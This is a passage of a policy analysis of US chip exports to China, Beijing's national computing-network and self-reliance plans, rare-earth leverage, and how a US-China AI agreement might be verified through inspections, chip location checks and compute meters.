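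By then the main obstacle was getting Beijing's approval. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, CNA). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small quantities had also come in through intermediaries. In July The Information had reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models, and wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

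That division suits a government that wants to replace American chips gradually. Changing hardware is riskier for training than for inference, because training requires so many chips to work in step. Beijing was therefore letting in American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, and trying to keep the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. Even so, 10,000 H200s are a useful allotment. At the efficiency Meta achieved when training Llama 3 405B, they could repeat that entire run in roughly four months.

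Nvidia's accounts also suggest that deliveries were modest. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China, about 2% of its revenue. The Hopper generation includes the H200, but Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from that chip (Financial Express, 2026). In the previous quarter, China accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Approves 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

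The sales figure and the stockpile are hard to reconcile. Sellers in mainland China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s in October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price of roughly $300,000, $2.4 billion would buy

$2.4 billion ÷ $300,000 × 8 = 64,000 chips

Nvidia presumably charges less than resellers, so the real number could be somewhat higher. It would still be much closer to several deliveries of 10,000 chips than to the 600,000 said to be in storage. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the two unnamed sources may have overstated how many there were.

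On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China" and had left them out of its sales forecast, CBS News reported in *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Kress was running Nvidia because Huang had resigned five days earlier over his extramarital affairs. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Political pressure is a plausible explanation, since the remote-access rule was a day old and Nvidia announced a board committee on export controls the same day. Weak demand is also plausible, since China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by The Vanguard USA (2026). Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, and Trump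 publicly welcomed the decision, Xinhua reported in *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

### Dependence needs a willing buyer

Chinese companies would gladly depend on Nvidia. Zhang Yuchun, a manager at the Chinese cloud company SuperCloud, said in December 2025 that training China's leading models still relied on Nvidia's chips. The tripled price of an H200 server suggests this was still largely true the following autumn. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. CNA puts their combined list price at more than $35 billion, over fourteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the October quarter.

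The Chinese government would not accept the same bargain. Soon after Trump's announcement in December 2025, its officials asked the big internet companies how many H200s they wanted and considered tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said that month that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outmaneuvering the American strategy (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026).

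The dependence argument goes wrong by treating China as a single customer, when its developers and its government want different things. A developer that has to train a model this year wants the best chip it can buy, while a government that expects another cut-off wants its companies to get used to alternatives. The government's preference counts for more because it controls imports. It can also let in just enough American chips to keep its developers competitive while they learn to use Huawei's. In that case, American sales help China make the transition that the policy is meant to prevent.

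The outcome is weaker evidence about Huawei, because most of the H200s never reached a Chinese data centre and nobody has seen how large numbers of them would affect Huawei's sales. As for American research, Nvidia can pay for its next chips without the China revenue. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter when it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China. A 25% duty on all of those sales would have brought the government about $600 million.

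### Had earlier bans already destroyed trust?

Those who favour sales can reply that Washington tested the idea too late. Chinese companies that built their systems around the A100, the A800 or the H20 lost access to each chip in turn. On this view, no sensible buyer would then depend on an American licence, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 shows the damage done by the earlier bans. Huang's complaint that the controls fuelled Huawei's rise fits this argument.

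Chinese commentators describe a similar pattern. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade-research academy, said of Washington's controls, "It eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses." Global Times is state-run and Beijing has an interest in blaming Washington, but the sequence of bans and reversals is documented.

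The reply is partly persuasive. Chinese developers built on Nvidia when they could buy its chips freely, and they have not yet stopped using it despite years of restrictions. But Beijing wanted to make its own chips before the controls began, and it might have limited imports anyway once Huawei had an adequate alternative. The H20 and H200 episodes cannot settle the matter, because both came after trust had broken down.

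Even if the reply is right about the past, it creates a problem for anyone who wants to sell chips now. Washington can't restore trust with a licence that it may withdraw, and within a year of Trump's announcement the supply of H200s had also been interrupted. The threat of cutting China off may also be weaker than supporters hope. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told Global Times that Chinese companies could keep their current operations going for six to twelve months on the H20s and H200s they already have. They would run into trouble when they needed bigger clusters for their next flagship models.

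In November 2026, Trump told Fox News that the United States could let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. By then, Congress may have temporarily barred such sales, and the decision could fall to another president.

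## The case for self-reliance, and China's computing-network plan

Chinese planners have concluded from both the American bans and the later sales that a company that builds on American chips can lose its supply at any time. They set out their response in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides national policy from 2026 to 2030. The legislature approved the plan on 12 March 2026. HK01's *新華社發布《十五五規劃綱要》全18篇62章 全文睇清* reproduces the opening chapter, in which the government describes fiercer rivalry between great powers and rising protectionism, and concludes that China should concentrate on running its own affairs well.

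For chips, self-reliance means making them at home. The plan calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in several technologies, with integrated circuits first on the list, according to Euclera's English translation. Officials are to improve advanced chip manufacturing and develop high-density memory, high-performance AI chips and the basic software that runs on them. The passage on AI chips also mentions research into interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, but the emphasis is on speed. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. He finds the same push for speed in the American AI Action Plan.

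Liu Yunjie, the chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a state-backed network research centre in Nanjing, has made the case for compute in particular. His article appeared on 16 October 2026 in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, and Ginger River Review, a newsletter on Chinese policy, translated it. Liu argues that compute is a matter of national security because a shortage would hold back AI, manufacturing and even national defence. China's best chips are still behind, and it faces what he calls "a technology blockade imposed from abroad", so it can't copy a Western approach that relies on having the best chips. He says China should instead link its many computing centres into what would amount to one enormous computer.

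The history of the A100, A800 and H20 shows that Liu's fear of being cut off is justified. But Beijing also has other motives, because American offers of better chips have not changed its goal of self-reliance. Shortly before the plan was adopted, when H200s were already on offer, Arcesati wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that self-reliance remained the top priority. She expected China to use foreign chips for the most advanced tasks while its own manufacturers caught up. Beijing's later limits on H200 imports fit that description.

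### Can a network make up for weaker chips?

China's chips are scattered over many sites, and each chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. Liu's proposal is meant to overcome both handicaps, but better networks help much more with the scattering than with the weakness of the chips.

To train one model at two distant sites, engineers can give each site a copy of the model and part of the data. The sites then have to exchange their corrections so that the copies don't drift apart. For a model with 405 billion parameters, like Meta's Llama 3 405B, one full set of corrections stored as 16-bit numbers takes up 810 gigabytes. The Chinese government wants links of 400 and 800 gigabits a second between its computing hubs. At the lower speed, one transfer would take

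810 × 8 ÷ 400 ≈ 16 seconds

Thousands of chips would sit idle if they had to wait that long after every batch. Engineers can avoid most of the waiting by exchanging corrections less often, compressing them, or sending them while the chips work on the next batch. Lost data is another problem. Liu reports that in experiments on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halved transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% reduced it almost to zero.

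He also reports Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster. If that holds for very large models, China would lose little efficiency by training them across distant sites. Purple Mountain Laboratories develops such networks, so independent confirmation would be useful. The tests also compared distant chips with chips in one place, so they do not show whether either group is as good as Nvidia's.

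Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. At a trade fair in July 2026, Huawei showed a "supernode" of 1,024 Ascend 950 chips that work together like one computer. The China Securities Journal reporter 杨 (2026) writes in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* that it delivers 1 EFLOPS, or a quintillion operations a second, on 8-bit numbers. That is just under 1,000 trillion operations a second per chip. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion, so on paper it takes roughly two Ascend 950s to match one H100, and the supernode equals about 500 H100s. By the same arithmetic, a cluster of 100,000 Ascend 950s would calculate about as fast as 50,000 H100s, three times the number Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

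China can make up for weak chips by using more of them, if it can produce enough and supply the electricity to run them. The electricity is easier for China to supply than the chips. In Inner Mongolia, wind and solar power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) a kilowatt-hour, and data takes no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). However, a computing network does not increase chip production.

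### Official plans and a leaked draft

The computing network predates the current Five-Year Plan. In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to process data from the crowded east in western regions with spare land and power. It has since designated eight national computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres. UDN's *一體化算力網 2025年成型* reported that in December 2023 five agencies set targets for joining these into one network and wanted the hub regions to host at least 60% of new computing capacity. In April 2026 the leadership made the network one of six national infrastructure priorities, alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics.

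The largest spending figures come from an unpublished draft plan. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* cited unnamed sources as saying that Chinese agencies were preparing to spend about $295 billion (2 trillion yuan) on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, and scattered sites would form one network by 2028. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. With power-grid projects included, the total could reach at least $735 billion. The sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

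No known official text confirms the sum or the 80% share. Bloomberg asked the finance ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, for comment, but neither responded. About a week later the NDRC's spokeswoman, Li Chao, told a press conference that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network (黃, 2026, *發改委：截至3月底我國智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍*). That is hard to reconcile with a network paid for mainly by the state, though she may also have had private data centres in mind.

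The industry ministry's plan of 7 September gives the firmest official figures on the size of China's computing expansion. The ministry aims to raise AI computing capacity from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, with clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度*. It expects total investment of 3.8 trillion yuan, or about $560 billion, but this covers all information infrastructure, including telephone and broadband networks. The ministry also asks for more work on "adaptation" of domestic chips, which means getting software and equipment to run on them, but this request sets no minimum share for domestic chips.

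On 15 September the ministry and the NDRC published a companion plan for electronics manufacturing. Its first task is breakthroughs in every part of the chip industry, from design software and materials to factories and packaging. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, said in Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026) that the worst weaknesses were lithography machines, design software, and high-end materials and components. A network built from Chinese chips would therefore still depend on foreign technology further up the supply chain.

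The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, followed on 9 October with guidelines on developing advanced industries. The guidelines come from the highest level, but the computing network is only part of one of their 19 items (National Law Review, *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, 2026). Such documents generally state policy priorities and do not have the force of law (National Law Review, *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation*, 2026).

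China published a roadmap for communications networks on 26 November, a week after the American rule on remote access took effect. It calls for a single national platform to monitor and allocate computing resources, Global Times reported. Three agencies issued the roadmap together and had probably been working on it for much longer than a week, although the timing makes it look like a reply to Washington.

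| Document | Date (2026) | Status | Main provision on compute | Share for Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15th Five-Year Plan | 12 March | Approved by the legislature | Build a national computing network | None reported |
| Draft data-centre plan | June | Unpublished; unnamed sources | $295 billion over five years | At least 80% |
| Information and communications plan | 7 September | Industry ministry plan | 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 | None reported |
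| Electronics manufacturing plan | 15 September | Industry ministry and NDRC plan | Breakthroughs across the chip supply chain | None reported |
| Guidelines on advanced industries | 9 October | Party and cabinet policy direction | Continue building the network | None reported |
| Communications network roadmap | 26 November | Plan by three agencies | One platform to allocate compute | None reported |

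### How ambitious is the 2030 target?

The target works out at

9,800 ÷ 1,590 ≈ 6.2 times in five years

which is growth of about 44% a year. That is fast for any industry, yet slower than China's recent pace. Capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. In six months China had achieved about 85% of the growth that the target implies for the whole year, and from June it needs only about 40% a year to reach 9,800.

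The ministry may have chosen a number it was sure to beat. Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins, says in the DigiChina forum that China tends to exceed the targets in its clean-energy plans. Or the ministry may doubt that chip supply can keep up.

An EFLOPS total is also a rough measure. Huawei's supernode delivers 1 EFLOPS on 8-bit numbers but 2 on 4-bit numbers, so the same hardware can count double. A total of 9,800 EFLOPS would equal nearly 10 million H100s if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, and half as many if it counts 8-bit operations. The target also includes foreign chips, so China could reach it with many of them and still be far from self-reliant.

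### Comparing Chinese and American spending

Bloomberg compared the $295 billion with the roughly $725 billion that American companies such as Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Spread evenly over five years, the Chinese sum is $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the American companies' planned spending for 2026.

The real gap is smaller, because the Chinese figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, while the American figure consists of private spending. Xinhua reports that leading private computing companies had invested more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) in Inner Mongolia alone by mid-2026. Data centres also cost less to build in China, because labour, components and construction are cheaper and local governments offer incentives. The Chinese sum comes from a draft that may change, whereas the American companies have already committed much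 of their money.

The larger Chinese total of $735 billion is spread over several years and includes power-grid projects that American utilities would mostly pay for separately, so it is a less close match than it looks.

Spending is a poor measure of compute when the buyer can't get chips. Tencent invested 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, only 3% more than in 2024 and less than it had planned. Its president, Martin Lau, blamed the shortage of GPUs, saying the company had wanted to buy them but for a long time could not, according to 杨 (2026), in *腾讯汤道生：算力网系统远比想象复杂 关键是要把算力资源用好*. An extra billion dollars buys an American company more chips, but in China it may only raise the price of the chips already on the market.

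### How domestic-content rules create demand

An inferior chip normally stays inferior because few customers buy it. Its maker earns little to spend on the next version, and few outside engineers find the faults in its software. A domestic-content rule obliges customers to buy the chip anyway. The maker gets a steady income, and the customers' engineers have to make the software work. The Five-Year Plan describes the general idea as driving breakthroughs through practical use.

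Suppose, for illustration, that half of the $295 billion went on AI chips and servers. The reported 80% rule would then guarantee Huawei and its Chinese competitors about $118 billion in sales over five years, whatever Nvidia offered. The other 20% could go to foreign chips for the most demanding training.

China already uses milder methods. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management writes in the DigiChina forum that the finance ministry has proposed a 20% discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. Under such a rule a Chinese supplier could charge up to 25% more than a foreign one and still win, since

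125 × 0.8 = 100

He also cites reports that some data centres using Chinese AI processors pay up to 50% less for electricity. Rhodium Group estimates that Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable American system for the same computing power, so even at half price its electricity bill would be a quarter higher.

Developers have responded to these incentives. Zhipu AI adapted its GLM models to Huawei's chips before the Five-Year Plan was final, because public-sector customers expect this in practice, according to Sun. In May 2026, nine kinds of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, which makes it easier for sensitive industries to buy them.

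Developers who switch from Nvidia's chips bear much of the burden of self-reliance. They need more chips and more electricity for the same work, and they have to move their code away from Nvidia's software. Subsidies shift part of the expense to taxpayers, but the switch still takes up chips and engineers' time that developers could have used for other things, including safety tests.

For now, Chinese chipmakers hardly need the protection. Dong Longfei, a senior executive at the chip designer Moore Threads, told 杨 in July 2026 that demand for compute exceeded supply. During a shortage, reserving most of the state's orders for Chinese chips mainly affects who gets those chips, and state telecom companies might take some that private developers would have bought. The rule would matter more if the United States sold much better chips to China in a few years, as Trump has suggested it might,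 because investors in a Chinese chip factory could still count on the state's orders.

The Strategist's *China’s plan to scale its way to AI dominance* compares this policy with the one that made China the leading producer of electric cars, in which the state supported rapid expansion until domestic companies dominated the market. The comparison is only partly encouraging for Beijing, because Chinese chipmakers, unlike the carmakers, have to manage without an essential machine that only one foreign company makes.

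### Idle data centres in a country short of compute

Chinese companies complain that they can't get enough compute, while officials worry about unneeded data centres. Both can be right, because a small site in a remote province, with mixed chips and slow connections, is of little use to a company that wants to train a large model. In recent years local governments raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether there was enough power or demand, according to Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China in the DigiChina forum.

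Demand has meanwhile grown rapidly. Chinese AI services processed more than 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in March 2026, over 1,000 times as many as two years earlier, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026).

There are few good figures for how much capacity is idle. Guiyang Daily's *织就算力一张网* (2026) describes "islands" of compute that regions built separately and to different standards. It quotes Cao Zhiguang, an executive at the company that runs a large computing centre in Zhengzhou, who says that sharing work between sites has raised utilisation across the network from under 50% to full capacity. He was promoting his own company's work, and no large computing network stays completely full for long. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%,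 compared with 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state bodies that run their own servers, so the estimate seems to measure how widely organisations use cloud services and can't be used to work out how many AI chips are idle.

Pooling could still be the cheapest way for China to get more compute. If half of a group of chips were idle, using them all would double the useful output without any new chips. In practice the gain would be smaller. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told Yang that matching jobs to computing resources is very complex, because jobs differ in the hardware and storage they need and in how close they must be to their data. In the same newspaper, Fang Lei, another industry executive, argued that users should decide how to combine capacity from different suppliers, since they care most about the cost. The government's plans give more of that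 role to a national platform, which had attracted more than 10,000 business users by September 2026.

The plans also risk more waste. When Beijing declares an industry a national priority, every province has a reason to build capacity. 廉 (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has set aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers towards the cost of compute, and has created a 3-billion-yuan industry fund. Pan Helin, who advises the industry ministry, expects domestic servers to be in short supply during the plan period, but also warns against duplicated investment and idle equipment.

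President Xi Jinping evidently shares the concern. When he visited Ulanqab, another computing hub in Inner Mongolia, on 16 October 2026, he praised the growth of green computing but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, in which companies or regions ruin each other by copying investments and cutting prices. A week earlier, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026), the Central Committee and State Council had told officials to avoid bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, and said that those responsible for major losses from blind investment would be held to account. Xinhua's *China's five-year plan to elevate electronic information manufacturing sector* (2026) reports that the electronics plan adds an early-warning system for excess capacity.

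These warnings may restrain the weakest projects, but provincial leaders still face pressure to meet the targets for a national priority, even though they may have to answer for the losses if they build too much.

### Rare earths as counter-leverage

Self-reliance will take years. In the meantime, Beijing can retaliate against American restrictions by limiting exports of rare earths, metals used in the powerful magnets that go into electric motors, missiles and many other products. China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. That October it announced much wider controls, which also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese material, but it suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

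China uses export controls much as the US does. Each government requires a licence to export a product that the other side can't quickly replace, and can tighten or relax the licensing as talks proceed. The Five-Year Plan calls for China to "continuously strengthen" its advantage in rare earths.

The leverage seems to have worked at least once, when Washington traded the H20's return for progress on rare earths in July 2025. Beijing was unenthusiastic about the chip afterwards, which suggests that it valued the ability to make Washington retreat more than the chips themselves. An American administration considering a new chip restriction now has to take into account what Beijing might withhold in return.

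Like the chip controls, though, China's threat to restrict rare earths gives the countries it targets a reason to find their own supply. American and allied companies have mined and refined rare earths before and can do so again at a price, while no Chinese company has yet matched ASML's best chipmaking machines. If both countries keep using their controls, China's advantage may well shrink first.

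## The case for limiting the race by agreement

Denying China chips, selling it older ones and building a domestic chip industry are all ways of doing better in the race. Some researchers think the race itself is the main danger. A company or government that fears losing has a reason to release a system before anyone understands it, and a serious accident could hurt both countries, whichever was ahead. They propose that Washington and Beijing agree on limits that each can verify.

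Neither government has gone that far. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and they agreed to hold talks on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. But Trump opposes global rules, and Beijing dismissed a slowdown proposal from the American industry as fearmongering, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

### What racing is supposed to achieve

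*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against putting off AI regulation until a country has won the race. Many politicians and companies favor this delay because they think an extra month of speed adds more to national security than regulation would. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes the three premises it depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down noticeably, and that coming first protects a country more than the rushed systems endanger it.

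Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index on whether a lead lasts. The index tracks scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI compute as China at the time, and nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Abiri attributes the narrowing to the quick spread of knowledge, as developers find cheaper methods, companies publish their models, and researchers change jobs.

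The figures are almost two years old, and they measure the gap in votes rather than time. A Chinese developer could match every American model within a few months and still be a few months behind, because American developers would have released better models by then. A lead of a few months can therefore last for years. Abiri's evidence is strongest against the hope that a single period of faster development will decide the race.

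Abiri argues that good rules often help companies, rather than slow them down, by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim is about environmental regulation, which has generally had small effects on competitiveness. The comparison works for light rules, such as a duty to publish test results, which might delay a developer by a few days. But a duty to understand how a model reaches its answers could delay it by many months, and a company in a race is most tempted to skip the precautions that take longest.

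On security, Abiri expects lightly regulated AI to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation at first, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. A country that races would be accepting permanent risks in return for a temporary advantage. Whether the risks are permanent depends on the system. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and a system that escaped human control might be impossible to switch off.

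Some supporters of chip denial could accept much of this. Amodei wants democracies to have a lead so that they can use part of it to proceed more cautiously, and a lead of a few years would be enough for that. Abiri mainly addresses governments that use the race as an excuse not to regulate. Abiri's argument also implies that each country should regulate regardless of what the other does, since recklessness harms the reckless country too. Governments that believed this would have little need for an agreement.

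### Why each country might stop if the other did

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is also a reason to cooperate instead. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, a rival about to lose might attack before the system was finished, and developers in a hurry might lose control of it. The winner's government would also gain enough power to threaten democracy at home.

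They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Some invented values show the difference. Each number is what an outcome is worth to one country:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
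| This country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This country races | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that the other country holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better when

4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3

A government with these values would join an agreement if it were more than two-thirds sure that the other side would comply, and inspections could give it that confidence. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better however sure the government was that the other side would comply, so inspections would not change its choice.

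The argument therefore depends on what leaders believe they would gain by winning alone. Trump seems to think they would gain a lot. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Katzke and Futerman would say he underestimates the danger to the winner. Most of the evidence for that danger is reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, so a sceptical president can easily dismiss it.

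### Chips in return for inspections

An agreement also needs to offer China something. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes access to chips. The proposal is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

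Under Belfield's plan, each government would regulate its own frontier developers. Developers would report large training runs in advance, assess the risks, open their data centres to auditors and eventually pass independent tests before releasing a model. An international agency would then certify each country's regulatory system. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without certification from importing advanced chips.

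The AI supply chain is in some ways easier to control than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield assumes, though, that better models will continue to need much more compute, and concedes that the plan would be far less attractive if developers found much more efficient methods or could train models across scattered sites.

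Belfield's agreement would change the purpose of export controls by rewarding a country for regulating its developers. The American conditions on H200 sales do not require a Chinese buyer to make its models safer.

Beijing's response to the H200 suggests that chips may not be much of an incentive. It held up most of the imports even though the United States asked for no safety commitments in return. A treaty right to the newest chips might be worth more than access to the H200, an older chip sold under a licence that Washington could revoke. But China has seen several earlier permissions disappear, so it would want strong guarantees, and the offer will lose value as Huawei's chips improve.

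Washington would also have to give up withholding chips from China for other reasons, such as trade, while China was complying. In December 2026 Congress was instead moving towards a temporary ban on Blackwell sales, which would remove the most attractive incentive for China. Belfield's plan also includes a joint American and allied project to train frontier models, which would reach agreements with adversaries only in its final phase. Beijing would probably see such a project as a bigger competitor.

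### Could either country catch the other cheating?

An agreement would mainly restrain the honest country if the other could cheat in secret. A forbidden training run would be harder to detect than a missile test, which satellites can spot, because it looks much like any other work in a data centre. Governments also have little experience of checking training runs. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and Britain have relied on the compute figures that developers report and have had no independent technical way to verify them.

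*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors keep track of the chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. This needs no new technology and could begin at once if the host country let the inspectors in.

New chips could also report where they are. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, its distance from the server is at most

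300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres

so it cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. The weak point is the key. A government that extracted it could have another machine in Singapore answer for the chip. Nvidia's own tracking software is meant for commercial customers, and a treaty would need something that a determined state could not fake.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a register of its work, and that inspectors rerun some of the jobs at a site both countries trust. They would then check whether the remaining unaccounted time was enough for a forbidden run. Meta reports that training Llama 3 405B took about 31 million chip-hours.

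Suppose inspectors could account for 90% of the work done on similar chips. At a site with 10,000 chips, the remaining 10% would be 720,000 chip-hours a month, and secretly repeating Meta's run would take about three and a half years. In a country with a million chips, the same 10% would allow two such runs a month. Inspectors would therefore have to account for a larger share of the work as the number of chips grew.

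They could also limit the speed of the cables between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones could still run a model that answers users in text, but it could not exchange corrections with other groups quickly enough to help train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing equipment.

The methods are at very different stages:

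| Method | What it would reveal or prevent | Readiness | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Number of chips at a declared site, and whether any leave | Possible now, with the host's consent | Scher and Thiergart |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | In use, but each company sees only its own customers | Ansari |
| Power monitoring | Where large computing sites are | Usable now, but cannot by itself tell AI from other heavy computing | Ansari |
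| Software that recognises training | Whether chips are training a model | 95% accurate in tests, but unproven against deliberate disguise | Ansari |
| Limits on cables | Joint training by separate groups of chips | Small changes to existing equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
| Location reports from chips | Roughly where each chip is | Needs better protection for the secret key | Scher and Thiergart |
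| Security processor added to existing chips | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | One version might take under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Meter inside the chip | How many calculations a chip has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. If work on meters started at the end of 2026, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then a large part of China's compute may run on Huawei's chips, which meters built into Nvidia's chips would not cover. China would have to build meters into its own chips or let inspectors count the chips SMIC's factories produce.

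China's computing-network plan might make parts of an agreement easier to verify. The platform Beijing wants for monitoring and allocating compute would presumably hold many of the usage records inspectors would ask for. Washington would still need a way to check that the records were complete.

The hardest violations to detect would involve chips that a government never declared. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each might be used together for a large training run, so inspectors could not ignore small data centres. As training methods improved, any fixed limit on compute would also allow more capable models. Scher and Thiergart put some hope in interviews and whistleblower protection, which other inspection regimes have used, but a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would be taking a grave personal risk.

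Within a few years, the two countries could probably check compliance with a modest agreement that limits the largest training runs at declared sites, if Chinese inspectors could enter OpenAI's site in Texas and American inspectors could enter data centres in Inner Mongolia. The obstacle to that access is mainly political. A ban on smaller or hidden projects would be much harder to enforce.

None of these methods measures how much a developer spends on safety. A limit on training would give companies more time, which they could use to develop better products. The governments could also require safety tests, and secure hardware might prove that testers had examined the real model. But Scher and Thiergart say the science of testing is still in its early stages, so a model could pass and still be dangerous.

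### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Official talks are much less ambitious than these proposals. Fudan University traces the talks to a meeting between Xi and President Biden in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

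Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but the main official accounts, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) and the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), do not mention it. The White House fact sheet covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He was confirming earlier remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026).

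The leaders signed nothing on AI in May, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up. In June, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*).

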